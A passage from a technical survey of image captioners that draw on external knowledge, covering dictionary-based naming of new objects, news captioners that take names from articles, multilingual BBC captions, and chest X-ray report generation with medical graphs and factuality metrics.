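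*NOC-REK* (Vo, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2022) got better results with a knowledge base of definitions of object names from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. The language model BERT turns each definition into a vector, and the captioner turns each of 50 image regions into a vector of the same length. The software then compares the region vectors with the definition vectors by their cosine, as CIDEr does with captions.

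For each image region, the model retrieves the word whose definition is most similar to that region. The five best matches go to the decoder along with the image regions. Training covers only 72 kinds of object, but Vo and colleagues expanded the store to 600 definitions for testing, without retraining the model. This can work because the definitions of related things have similar vectors. A captioner trained on horses will place a region showing a zebra somewhere near the definitions of other animals, so it can retrieve the newly added definition of a zebra.

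Average F1 on the eight withheld objects was 76.3, up from 64.3 for the best earlier system. Part of the improvement came from a second stage of training, which rewarded captions for a high CIDEr score and for including the retrieved words. Without that stage, F1 was 67.7. The higher F1 is evidence that the captioner got better at naming objects, although Vo and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately.

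The eight objects are an easy test, however, because they were chosen to resemble objects in the training data. This was one reason for introducing *nocaps*, a larger benchmark with nearly 400 new kinds of object. On the nocaps validation pictures that contain only new objects, the dictionary-based captioner had a CIDEr score of 100.7. The best of its rivals, VIVO, which had been pretrained on the names of these objects, scored 87.5. On the corresponding test pictures, the dictionary-based captioner scored 77.4, below both VIVO (80.1) and human captions (91.6).

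With the full knowledge base, the captioner described "a woman sitting in a chair holding an accordion". When Vo and colleagues removed the names of the new nocaps objects, it called the accordion a keyboard, so in this case the knowledge base had prevented a factual error. The CIDEr scores don't show how often this happened. Removing the new names lowered the score on pictures of new objects from 100.7 to 77.2, but removing the COCO names instead lowered it almost as far, to 79.0, so much of the drop must have some other cause. Retrieval also makes mistakes. For another picture it returned both "accordion" and "piano", which look alike, although the caption used the right one.

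### Falling back to a broader word

An ontology can also help a captioner avoid a name it isn't sure of. Suppose a recogniser gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a blackbird, 35% a crow and 20% a starling. Any one of these names is more likely to be wrong than right. But the ontology lists all three as birds, and their probabilities add up:

P(bird) ≥ 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.95

A system could then write the most specific word whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. If the recogniser's probabilities are reliable, this replaces many wrong names with correct but vaguer ones.

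The idea is older than the captioning systems above. *YouTube2Text*, by Guadarrama, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, described short video clips with sentences made of an actor, an action and an object. When the system couldn't make an accurate prediction, it looked for a less specific answer that was still plausible. Wu and colleagues mention another early system that represented the scene in the Web Ontology Language, a standard format for ontologies, and then converted it into text.

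More recent work mostly uses WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. *VISIR* (2019) applies it to image labels, adding "insect" to "ant" but leaving out "hymenopteran" because the word is too rare on the web. *Describing Sets of Images with Textual-PCA* (2022) looks for a phrase that fits a whole set of pictures. As the captioner writes, the software considers the 12 most probable next words and can merge "chair" and "bench" into "seat". *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) uses DBpedia's classes to replace names in training captions with general words, much as Sharma and colleagues did for their dataset. These projects had other aims, and none tested how many false names a fallback to general words removes from captions of single photographs.

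Such a test would need a score that separates vague answers from wrong ones, which recognition accuracy doesn't do. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) uses such a score for naming the subject of a picture. A language model compares each answer with the correct label. "Dog" for a samoyed counts as correct but generic, while "cat" for a dog counts as wrong. The same scheme could be applied to the names in captions, but the language model isn't given the picture. If the label is only "dog", it accepts "samoyed" as a more specific correct answer even when the dog is a poodle.

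A list of categories can also make captions worse if it serves as a checklist. *CaptionQA* (2025) scores captions by how well a model can answer questions about a picture from the caption alone. Compared with prompts for a long caption, prompts that included hints from a taxonomy of visual details lowered the share of questions the model could answer by 8.8% on average and lowered accuracy by 10.8%. Both measures fell in 23 of 25 categories. *CaptionQA* attributes the declines to captioners inventing details for categories where the picture offered no evidence.

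### Typical facts and particular photographs

ConceptNet reasonably links "beach" to "driftwood", but if only one beach photograph in ten shows driftwood, a captioner that mentions it whenever it detects a beach will be wrong nine times out of ten. The link is more useful when the picture already provides some evidence, such as a long brown shape on the sand that could be driftwood or a seal. Knowledge of what usually lies on beaches is then a good reason to prefer one interpretation.

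Captioners already learn many such associations from their training captions, and sometimes rely on them too much, as when one added a fork to a plate of broccoli. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* cites a hypothesis that object hallucination happens mainly because certain kinds of object regularly appear together. If so, a database of typical associations could make the problem worse, though it could also help in unclear cases like the brown shape. The ConceptNet experiments on COCO measured only overlap with human captions, so they don't show which effect is larger.

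Better selection of facts helps only partly. *VCD* (2024) points out that much of ConceptNet, such as the fact that cars can carry people, can't be seen in a picture. Its software ranks a fact higher if it mentions another object in the image, so a fact linking cars and people moves up when a man is standing near a car. This makes the fact more relevant, but it doesn't show that the man arrived in the car. ConceptNet is better suited to tasks that call for a guess, as in *A-CAP* (2023), where a captioner uses it to predict what will happen after a series of pictures.

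Concept databases also can't be used to identify the particular beach in a photograph, because ConceptNet's entry for "beach" applies equally to Brighton and Bondi. When Nikiforova et al. gave their captioner ConceptNet terms, it produced no correct encyclopaedic facts. DBpedia does have entries for particular places, but Wu et al. and Mogadala et al. used it to look up ordinary words such as "dog" and "tooth". A captioner needs some clue to which beach is shown before it can use that beach's entry. For a press photograph, that clue is often in the accompanying article.

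## Names taken from news articles, from 2018

News articles usually name the people and places in their photographs, so a captioner that receives the article along with the picture doesn't have to recognise a footballer from pixels alone. The article serves as a small knowledge base for the photograph, but the captioner still has to choose among its names, and a long article may mention dozens. This choice matters a great deal for *New York Times* captions, since *Transform and Tell* reports that 97% of them contain at least one named entity and that entities make up about a quarter of their words.

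### Templates with slots for names

The first neural captioners of this kind wrote the sentence first and chose the names afterwards. *Entity-aware Image Caption Generation* (Lu, Whitehead and colleagues, 2018) used Flickr photographs that had hashtags but no article. Its captioner writes a template such as "PERSON holding signs protest against ORGANIZATION outside BUILDING in LOCATION", and separate software then fills in the names.

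Lu and colleagues made training templates by trimming captions from the news agency Reuters to their main words and replacing each name with its type in DBpedia. The footballers Eric Bailly and Jesse Lingard both became ATHLETE. This makes rare names much easier to handle, because a decoder would give any one footballer's name a very low probability, while the slot ATHLETE gets the combined probability of all of them.

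The software fills the slots as follows:

1. It collects other Flickr posts with the same hashtags from a seven-day window around the photograph's date, ignoring very common tags such as #concert.
2. It finds the names in those posts, looks up their types in DBpedia and keeps the five most frequent names of each type.
3. It tries every combination of candidates and treats each combination as a small graph, with the names as nodes.

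The weight of the link between two names h and t depends on how often they occur together:

H(h, t) = mentions of h and t together / max(mentions of h, mentions of t)

The method chooses the combination with the largest total weight. If the posts mention the village of Colney 20 times, a hospital 16 times, and the two together 12 times, the link between them has a weight of 12/20, or 0.6. A hospital mentioned with Colney only once would have a link weight of at most 0.05. For a picture of a strike, the method produced a caption about junior doctors with signs, protesting against the Tories outside the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital in Colney. The date came from the camera's record.

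A caption can misstate the relationship between names that often occur together. One test photograph shows Joe Kelly pitching for the Boston Red Sox against the Baltimore Orioles, but the system described him as an Orioles pitcher playing against the Orioles. Kelly and the Orioles were both at the game, so a high link weight between them did not help. Lu and colleagues suggest adding information about how the candidates are related, and a triple giving Kelly's team might have prevented the mistake.

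On 2,594 Flickr photographs, the system's entity F1 was 39.7. A conventional captioner, trained on captions that included the names, scored 1.2. A program that summarised the retrieved posts without using the picture scored 35.4, so the names came largely from the posts. Lu and colleagues counted matches by hand and allowed loose ones, so these scores aren't comparable with the later ones for news photographs.

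They also had people rate 259 captions from 0 to 3, where 1 meant that a caption was on the right topic but had obvious errors. The system averaged 0.87, which was the best score of the four systems compared but still poor for anyone who needs accurate captions.

Biten and colleagues (2019) used templates to caption photographs in news articles. They also released GoodNews, a collection of more than 460,000 captioned *New York Times* photographs that became a standard test. As Hu, Chen and Jin (2020) explain in *ICECAP*, the decoder attends to regions of the picture and sentences of the article while it writes a template. Software then ranks the article's sentences, either by their similarity to the finished template or by how much attention the decoder paid to them when it wrote the slot. It goes down the ranking and fills the slots with names of the right type, in the order they appear.

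A method that fills in names from a news article can find the right sentence and still take the wrong name from it. For a picture that needed two people's names, one such method put "Keira Knightley" in both slots in the caption. The relevant sentences contained the right names, but the method had no way to match each name to its slot.

### When no name fits the slot

A template determines which kinds of name a caption needs before any software has checked whether the article contains them. *Transform and Tell* gives the example "PERSON speaks at BUILDING in DATE". If the article reports a mayor's speech but doesn't say where she gave it, nothing in the article can correctly fill the BUILDING slot.

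When Lu and colleagues can't find a name for a slot, they use a general word instead, so ATHLETE becomes "Athlete". This makes the caption vaguer but not false. However, the fallback only works when there is no candidate of the right type. If the article about the mayor mentions a hospital she opened last year, the software has a candidate for the building slot and will probably give the hospital as the location of her speech.

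A slot can also lack a matching name because the database has classified the right name poorly. Lu and colleagues found that their software had labelled Bob Dylan a writer in a caption about a concert. His name would then not match a slot for a musician, even if it appeared in every post.

Sometimes the template itself is wrong, and no choice of names can make the caption true. Another test picture shows the basketball player Patrick Patterson at a film premiere in Toronto, but the captioner generated a template about a protest. The finished caption named the right festival and city, but described supporters of a ban protesting outside the festival.

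### Spelling names piece by piece

*Transform and Tell* describes a captioner that writes names directly, without templates. Its vocabulary consists of about 50,000 pieces of text instead of whole words. Byte-pair encoding builds this vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging common sequences. A common word is a single piece, while a rare name such as "Varshini" is split into several, including "arsh". The decoder can therefore write a name that never appeared in its training captions.

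Before it writes each piece, the decoder attends separately to four sets of vectors:

- 49 patches of the picture
- up to 512 tokens of the article
- up to four faces
- up to 64 detected objects

The decoder joins the four results into one vector and uses it to predict the next piece. The face vectors come from a network trained to tell people apart, so they carry more information about identity than ordinary image patches. They don't come with names, so the decoder has to learn from its training captions how to match faces with names.

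On GoodNews, CIDEr rose from 13.1 for the template method to 53.8, and entity F1 rose from 6.98 to 20.30. But a version that received only the article, without the picture, already had an entity F1 of 17.6 (precision 19.3, recall 16.1). Most of the improvement in names therefore came from better use of the text. A model can learn, for example, that captions tend to name whoever the article is mainly about, which is often right even without the photograph.

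Using the picture's position in the article improved the accuracy of names more than adding face vectors did. *Transform and Tell* also introduced NYTimes800k, a larger *New York Times* collection that records where each picture appeared. Giving the captioner the text around the picture instead of the start of the article raised its precision for people's names from 29.7 to 35.4. Adding the face vectors raised it to 36.5.

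One example shows why a photograph's position in the article matters. A long article on Japan's shortage of day care workers opens with Erica Takato, but the photograph, from the middle of the article, shows a male nursery school teacher holding out a bug to his class. The version of the captioner without the image produced a caption about Ms. Takato. The version with image attention did too, and added a son called Kishiko and children called Kaiti and Kaitama, both aged three. When the captioner used the text around the photograph, it produced "A day care center in Tokyo."

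The children's names look invented, which can happen when a decoder assembles names from fragments. Software that fills slots from an article can choose the wrong name, but only one that appears in the article.

### Choosing the right sentence and the right face

Hu and colleagues kept the template but had the captioner fill in each name as it generated the slot. A retrieval network first ranks the article's sentences by how well they match the picture and keeps the best ten. Nobody had labelled which sentences were relevant, so Hu and colleagues trained the network on the photographs' captions, with every name replaced by its type. The network learns to match a picture of someone holding a snake to a sentence about a PERSON holding a snake, whoever the person is.

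The captioner then reads the ten sentences with numbered labels in place of names, such as PERSON-1 and PERSON-2, so that it can tell two people apart. When it writes a slot, a matching layer compares the decoder's current state with every word in the sentences, and the best match of the right type supplies the name. Training penalises bad templates and bad choices of name together:

loss = template loss + 0.2 × name loss

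This raised entity F1 on GoodNews to 12.03, compared with 7.97 for the better of Biten and colleagues' two sentence-ranking methods. Without the matching layer, the score was 9.93. When Hu and colleagues shortened the article to the ten selected sentences and gave them to Biten and colleagues' captioner, its CIDEr score fell slightly. The selection therefore seems to help only a captioner that can compare individual words within the sentences.

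Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens (2024) developed a module that matches the faces in a picture with names, as You, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Knowledge Completes the Vision*. Together with sentence retrieval and other changes, it brought entity F1 on GoodNews to 24.90. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *EAMA* that this kind of training needs a visible face and helps only with people's names. People account for about a third of the entities in *New York Times* captions, so even perfect face naming would leave most names to be found by other means.

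### Entity-aware training in EAMA

Entity-aware training uses inputs, losses or extra tasks to make a captioner produce the right names. Hu and colleagues' name loss is an early example, and EAMA has one of the most explicit versions. *Beyond Generation* (2025) lists entity-aware training among the remedies for hallucination in captions and credits it to Cao and Wang (2021), whose work was on text summarisation. For image captioning, the news captioners are a better place to look for its origin.

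Zhang and colleagues first tested multimodal language models that hadn't been trained on news captions, and these tended to leave out names. On GoodNews, LLaVA-v1.5's captions averaged 1.22 entities, correct or not, compared with 3.43 in the journalists' captions. Ordinary training on news captions helped considerably. Zhang and colleagues then trained one of the models, InstructBLIP, on captioning and two other tasks at the same time.

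In the sentence selection task, the model receives the picture and one sentence, and must answer yes or no. The correct answer for a sentence s depends on E, the set of entities in the journalist's caption that could be visible, which leaves out things like dates:

answer(s) = yes, if s contains at least one entity in E; otherwise no

The sentences with the answer "no" come from the same article, which makes the task harder than usual image-text matching, where the wrong sentences describe unrelated pictures. A sentence about tennis politics and a sentence about Novak Djokovic's latest match may have the same topic and similar wording, so the model has to attend to who each sentence mentions.

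In the entity selection task, the model receives the picture, the article and a list of all the names that software found in the article. It must write out the names that also appear in the journalist's caption, in the caption's order. In one example, the list includes Wimbledon, England, Novak Djokovic, the ATP (the body that runs men's professional tennis), Wednesday and Justin Gimelstob, a former board member. The correct answer is "Novak Djokovic, Wimbledon, ATP". The task includes names of things that can't be seen in the picture, because captions often mention them.

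The total loss is a weighted sum. For GoodNews, Zhang and colleagues used:

loss = caption loss + 0.5 × sentence selection loss + 0.25 × entity selection loss

For a new photograph, the trained model uses both skills to pick out the relevant sentences and names from the whole article. Software adds the sentences to the usual extract from the article, removes duplicates and restores the original order, keeping up to 600 words. It also adds the names, after a phrase such as "The possible related entities are:". The same model then writes the caption from the photograph and this text.

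Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on NYTimes800k. For the last row of the table, they supplied the correct sentences and names, which they had worked out from the journalists' captions. This is impossible in real use, but it shows how much improving the selection could help.

| Version | Entity precision | Entity recall | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on captioning only | 29.22 | 31.32 | 82.70 |
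| Trained on all three tasks | 29.15 | 31.45 | 84.45 |
| The same, with its own selections as input | 29.79 | 32.24 | 87.00 |
| Trained on captioning only, with correct selections as input | 35.71 | 37.10 | 94.27 |

The extra training tasks hardly changed the accuracy of names. Reusing the selections helped a little more, but the full method gained less than one point each in precision and recall. CIDEr rose by 4.3 points, so the method looks more successful if the names aren't checked.

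Correct selections helped much more, but nearly two thirds of the names in the captions still didn't match the journalist's. One reason is that the article often doesn't contain the journalist's names. EAMA reproduced 50.6% of the reference names that were in its input text and 13.2% of those that weren't. Together, these rates and its overall recall of 32.2% imply that only about half of the reference names were in the text. A photographer's notes may be the only source for the rest. The writing step also introduced errors, since the captioner was given the right names and still used others.

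For entities that never occurred in its training data, EAMA had a precision of 29.7 and a recall of 28.2, close to its figures for all entities. This is an advantage of taking names from an article, because newspapers can write about people who were unknown when the model was trained.

### What an entity F1 of 28 means

You and colleagues collected the GoodNews scores of many captioners. The table includes one by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), who gave LLaVA prompts that indicate how well the text matches the picture. The last two columns are estimated from precision, recall and the average of 3.43 entities in a journalist's caption. For example, a recall of 28.92% means about 0.99 matching names per caption. With a precision of 27.58%, the captioner writes about 3.6 names per caption, of which about 2.6 don't match.

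| Captioner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Matching names per caption | Other names per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues (2019) | 8.23 | 6.06 | 6.98 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| *Transform and Tell* (2020) | 22.20 | 18.70 | 20.30 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens (2024) | 24.30 | 25.54 | 24.90 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) | 30.19 | 26.57 | 28.26 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 27.58 | 28.92 | 28.23 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

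F1 quadrupled in five years, and a name in a caption became much more likely to be right, but the number of unmatched names stayed between two and three per caption. The newer captioners mostly added correct names without removing many doubtful ones. Xu, Gao and colleagues' system has almost the same F1 as EAMA but fewer unmatched names, so it may be the better choice for a newspaper that worries more about mistakes than omissions.

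The 72% of EAMA's names that count as mismatches aren't necessarily all false. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the journalist wrote that Elizabeth Warren and Julián Castro spoke after a debate in Miami. EAMA generated "Julian Castro", without the accent, and added Amy Klobuchar and Cory Booker. An exact comparison counts all three names as mismatches. Klobuchar and Booker took part in the debate, but placing them in the photograph is a real error if it shows only the two people the journalist named.

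Matching names don't guarantee a true caption either. Another photograph shows the footballers Julie Ertz of the United States and Lucy Bronze of England at the SheBelieves Cup in March. EAMA's caption had Lucy Bronze of England competing for the ball with Crystal Dunn of the United States in a quarterfinal of the Women's World Cup, so both the American player and the tournament were wrong. Bronze and the two countries still match. By a hand count, three of the caption's five entities are correct and three of the reference's six are present, which gives an F1 of about 55, roughly twice the average.

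Hu and colleagues call entity F1 an "optimistic metric" because it ignores the context in which a name appears. They are right about the Orioles pitcher, whose caption names him correctly but makes a false claim about him. For Julian Castro, however, the score is too pessimistic. Entity F1 can't be converted into an error rate unless people check the captions against the photographs.

*Transform and Tell* found that the software used to collect GoodNews often lost an article's opening paragraphs, which tend to contain the most important names. Some pictures came from a sidebar of recommended stories and were unrelated to the article. A captioner could get the names right for these pictures only by luck or by recognising the subject.

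You and colleagues' own system, MERGE, which adds a database pairing names with pictures, raised F1 on GoodNews to 32.40.

### Nine languages and no score for names

Until recently, nearly all of this research was on English. Chen, Plum and colleagues (*MUNIChus*, 2026) collected BBC photographs, captions and articles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Sinhala and Urdu. They used about 145,000 pictures for training and 9,000 for testing. They compared prompting multimodal language models with instructions, sometimes with a few examples, to fine-tuning them (training them further on the BBC captions).

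Fine-tuned small models did best on average. Aya-vision-8b, with 8 billion weights, averaged a CIDEr score of 56.3, and Llama-3.2-11B averaged 44.8. The best prompted model was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which scored 36.2 when the prompt included three random examples from the training set. Fine-tuning more than doubled the best prompting result on BLEU-4, another measure of word overlap, from 3.6 to 8.4. It did not double the best CIDEr score, although Chen and colleagues say that it more than doubled the best prompting results.

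The averages combine very different results across languages. In Japanese, fine-tuned Aya scored 92.6 and GPT-4o only 21.8. In Arabic and Indonesian the two scored nearly the same, and in Sinhala GPT-4o did clearly better, scoring 19.0 against 10.2 for Aya and 11.5 for Llama. Sinhala also has the smallest training set, at 2,418 pictures, and Chen and colleagues think the models' original training included too little Sinhala for fine-tuning to make up the difference.

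None of these scores measures whether the names are right. Chen and colleagues left out entity precision and recall because they require software that finds names in text, which is scarce and unreliable for Sinhala and Urdu. Fine-tuning on BBC captions also teaches a model how the BBC words them, which raises CIDEr whether or not the captions become more accurate.

Agreeing with the reference caption in different words adds little to a caption's CIDEr score. For example, the BBC wrote "Patricia Tomlinson and her friends arranging flowers at Oak Court in Blaby", and GPT-4o's English caption was "Residents at Oak Court enjoy a flower-arranging class in Blaby." GPT-4o left out the woman's name and may have guessed that there was a class, but most of its caption agrees with the BBC's.

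GPT-4o came out in 2024, and companies have since released much more capable models. The comparison shows that small models gain a lot from training on news captions, but not that they would beat the best models now available, which may also be better at choosing names from an article.

### Photographs without their article

All the GoodNews and BBC tests supply the right article with each picture. An archive or a fact-checker may have only the picture, and must first search for the article. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the collection they search contains the photograph itself.

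*Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system entered in the EVENTA contest, which used some 200,000 articles from CNN and *The Guardian*. The system searches for similar-looking pictures, checks the best candidates by matching small details such as corners and edges, and then takes text from the associated article. It ranked the correct article first for 94.5% of the pictures in the final test. Because the method compares fine details, such a high figure suggests that the collection usually held the same photograph or a close variant.

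The system next describes the picture in general terms and finds the parts of the article most similar to that description. A language model combines the description and these passages into a caption of 300 to 350 words. The model receives no image, so if the description mentions only "a man at a podium", it has to infer from the article who he is. It is instructed to use about 70% article information and 30% visual description, which gives it many opportunities to attach true statements about the event to the wrong person in the picture.

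The captions scored only 15.6 on CIDEr, although retrieval was nearly perfect. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may add details that neither the picture nor the article supports, but the contest's scores don't measure how often this happens. The contest ranked entries by an overall score for retrieval and captioning combined, and theirs scored 0.451. The entry described in *Hierarchical Multi-Modal Retrieval for Knowledge-Grounded News Image Captioning* (2026) came fifth with 0.282. That system also considers an article's headline and where its pictures appear.

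Finding a useful article is much harder when the photograph's own article isn't in the collection. Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues tested this in *NewsRECON* (2026) with nearly 89,000 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, after removing those that contained the test pictures. Their system predicts where and when a photograph was taken rather than writing a caption, but a captioner would need much the same information. A language model first writes up to five plausible captions for each article. The system compares these with the photograph, then reorders the best-matching articles by how well their places and dates fit.

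The system's best guess at the place was right for 30.0% of the test pictures, and its best guess at the date for 3.2%. In a test on other pictures, recall of articles from the right place and time was 2.1% for the top-ranked article and 5.4% for the top five. A captioner that took its names from the top-ranked article would therefore nearly always describe a different event, though possibly one in the right city.

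Retrieved articles can still help a model that uses them as clues. When Tonglet and colleagues gave the top three articles to Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, the share of pictures it located correctly rose from 32.5% to 35.5%. But in a sample of 50 pictures they checked by hand, the articles corrected five wrong locations and made six correct ones wrong. They conclude that the model should not always rely on what it retrieves.

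## Medical reports and clinical knowledge graphs, from 2019

A radiology report is a long caption for a medical image. For a chest X-ray, the radiologist describes normal and abnormal findings in the heart, lungs and bones, then summarizes the most important ones. Most research on generating reports automatically uses chest X-rays because hospitals have released large collections of them with the original reports. The best known are IU X-Ray, with 7,470 images from Indiana University, and MIMIC-CXR, with about 377,000 images from a hospital in Boston.

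The captioner of an X-ray doesn't have to work out who or what it shows, as the captioner of a news photograph does, because the organs are nearly always the same. Medicine also has established lists of what can go wrong with those organs, so a small knowledge graph can cover most common findings. Researchers in this field also developed measures of clinical error early, because ordinary caption scores can miss a dangerous mistake.

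### How one word reverses a finding

Radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, used software to mark up about 221,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, and nearly a quarter of the marked observations were things the radiologist had noted as absent. Word-overlap metrics can miss such negations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *When Radiology Report Generation Meets Knowledge Graph*, compare two sentences that are identical except that one has "with evidence" of a lung disease and the other "without evidence". They mean opposite things but score 0.9 out of 1 on BLEU-1, which counts matching single words.

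CheXbert F1 compares findings instead of words. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained a language model to read a report and label 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. The usual labels are positive, negative, uncertain and blank, which means that the report doesn't mention the observation. Software labels both the generated report and the radiologist's, then compares the positive findings:

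precision P = positive findings in both reports / positive findings in the generated report

recall R = positive findings in both reports / positive findings in the radiologist's report

CheXbert F1 combines the two in the same way as entity F1.

Many papers count only five common observations: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), partly collapsed lung tissue, and lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.

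RadGraph F1 compares more of the text. Jain and colleagues' software turns each report into a small graph whose nodes are medical terms. Each term is either a body part or an observation, and every observation also has a label: present, uncertain or absent. Links show where an observation is located, what it modifies or what it suggests. The score is:

RadGraph F1 = 2 × matching items / (items in the generated report + items in the radiologist's report)

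Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, define three versions of their reward. In the simple version, an item is a term with its label. The partial version also checks whether the term has a link, and the complete version checks the link's type and the term it leads to.

Suppose a radiologist wrote "The heart is enlarged without pleural effusion", and two captioners described the same X-ray:

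| Generated report | Words also in the radiologist's report | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart is enlarged with pleural effusion" | 6 of 7 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| "The heart is enlarged" | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The longer report contains a false finding. It loses marks on CheXbert F1 because only one of its two positive findings is correct. It also loses marks on RadGraph F1 because "effusion" has the label "present" instead of "absent", but "heart", "enlarged" and "pleural" still match, so it scores 0.75. The shorter report contains nothing false, but its RadGraph F1 is lower because it omits two of the radiologist's four terms. All three versions of RadGraph F1 give these results.

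CheXbert F1 ranks the two reports correctly here, but its labels don't record details such as which lung has the problem. RadGraph F1 seems to be a better measure for real reports. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, described in *Faithful AI in Medicine*, it agreed with radiologists' judgements of factual accuracy more closely than BLEU or an F1 score based on the same 14 observations did.

Both measures also depend on software reading the reports correctly. Measured against one radiologist's labels, CheXbert's labels have an F1 of 0.798, close to another radiologist's 0.805. RadGraph's software scores 0.94 for terms and 0.82 for links on MIMIC-CXR, but 0.73 for links on reports from Stanford. The radiologist's report can also be wrong. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* cites discrepancy rates of 3% to 5% in everyday radiology.

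### Graphs filled from the picture

KERP, a system that Li, Liang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Knowledge-driven Encode, Retrieve, Paraphrase for Medical Image Report Generation*, was an early attempt to put a medical graph between the image and the text. For IU X-Ray, it works as follows:

1. **Encode.** The graph has 80 nodes, each standing for an abnormality such as "low lung volumes". Each node uses attention to gather information from the image and from related nodes. A classifier then estimates the probability that the abnormality is present.
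2. **Retrieve.** A decoder uses the nodes to choose a sequence of sentences from 87 templates. One template covers overinflated lungs, a flattened diaphragm and the chronic lung disease that often causes both.
3. **Paraphrase.** Another decoder rewrites the templates, using the nodes to add details and correct anything that doesn't fit the patient.

The links between nodes can combine medical knowledge with patterns learned from the data:

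link weight = λ × weight set in advance + (1 − λ) × weight learned by attention

Li and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the nodes detected abnormalities. AUC is the probability that an X-ray with the abnormality gets a higher score than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. On IU X-Ray, AUC was 0.612 for an ordinary image classifier, 0.674 with the abnormality graph, and 0.686 with a disease graph trained alongside it. But the graph versions also had extra attention layers, so the medical links may not account for all of the improvement.

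There is less evidence that the finished reports were more accurate. Crowd workers compared generated reports for 100 cases with the radiologists' originals, and preferred KERP's 57% of the time and an earlier system's 24%. They judged fluency and coverage along with correctness, and they weren't radiologists. The paraphrasing step may have removed useful content, since CIDEr was 31.8 for the templates alone and 28.0 after paraphrasing. Li and colleagues think the templates contained more of the significant phrases, such as disease names.

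KERP predicts which parts of its graph apply to an image. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (2023) notes that this recovers only part of the graph, and contrasts it with systems that supply the whole graph in advance.

Zhang and colleagues took the second approach, with a graph of 20 findings. The graph links findings that affect the same organ, and an extra node for the whole image links to every finding. Each finding's node starts as an attention-weighted average of the image features. The network then repeatedly mixes each node with its neighbours, so signs of one lung problem can affect the estimate for another. Before each sentence, the decoder uses attention to select the nodes that the sentence will describe.

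The graph contains very little medical knowledge, mainly which findings belong to the same organ, so it is closer to a simple ontology than to an encyclopaedia. It does not include the causes of pleural effusion, for example, and everything it holds about a particular patient comes from the X-ray.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graph on 2,902 IU X-Ray cases. They scored the reports with their own measure, MIRQI, which compares positive and negative findings and details such as location.

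| Captioner | CIDEr | MIRQI precision | MIRQI recall | MIRQI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Show, Attend and Tell* | 32.0 | 0.479 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| Sentence-by-sentence decoder, no graph | 26.8 | 0.472 | 0.470 | 0.462 |
| The same decoder with the graph | 30.4 | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.478 |

The graph improved precision as well as recall, so the system did not simply mention more findings. But the gain in F1 was only 0.016 over the same decoder without the graph, and 0.007 over the older captioner. In one published example, the radiologist had ruled out a pleural effusion, but the system with the graph twice reported a small one on the right.

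### What R2Gen remembers

R2Gen, from Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer*, has a memory but no medical graph. The memory is a matrix with three rows of 512 numbers. After each word, an attention step compares the matrix with itself and the latest word to produce new content. Two gates, which are sets of values between 0 and 1, then control how much of the old matrix to keep and how much of the new content to add:

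new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The updated matrix is a running summary of the report written so far. It adjusts the scale and offset of values inside the decoder, which affects the decoder's choice of the next word. The summary helps because radiology reports follow routines. For example, after a sentence about clear lungs, a radiologist will often rule out an effusion.

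The contents of R2Gen's memory matrix change with every word, unlike the learned memory vectors in some general captioners, which stay fixed after training. Anything the module has learned about typical reports is in the weights that control these updates. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes such memory modules as "a way of storing knowledge", but unlike a medical database, R2Gen's matrix has no entry for pneumonia that a doctor could read or correct.

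On MIMIC-CXR, adding R2Gen's memory and its connections to the decoder raised a plain transformer's recall of clinical findings from 0.224 to 0.273, while precision hardly changed, from 0.331 to 0.333. At these rates, if the radiologists' reports contained 100 findings, the plain transformer would report about 22 of them, plus 45 that the radiologists did not, while R2Gen would report about 27, plus 55 that they did not. These counts are rough because the published scores are averages over 14 categories, but they suggest that the memory made reports more complete without making them more reliable.

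The labels for this test came from CheXpert, CheXbert's rule-based predecessor. Smit and colleagues found that CheXpert could misread negations, as when it labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as a positive finding of a fracture.

### Graphs used only in training

A medical graph can also be used only during training, so that the finished captioner looks nothing up when it writes. For example, Delbrouck and colleagues first trained a small transformer to predict the words of radiologists' reports. They then had it write its own reports and used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights, with RadGraph F1 as the reward.

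With the partial version of RadGraph F1 as the reward, CheXbert F1 rose from 44.8 to 62.2 out of 100 on MIMIC-CXR and from 33.1 to 49.1 on X-rays from Indiana, which weren't in the training data. The reward didn't use CheXbert, so these gains are good evidence that the reports agreed better with the radiologists' on important findings. The choice of reward matters, since rewarding CIDEr had increased object hallucination in several of Rohrbach and colleagues' captioners.

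Making the reward more detailed didn't help. The complete reward, which requires the right link to the right term, raised CheXbert F1 only to 51.4. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that its link requirement was too strict.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a system trained with both RadGraph and CheXbert rewards. This may well produce better reports, but neither score is then an independent test, because the model has been optimised for both.

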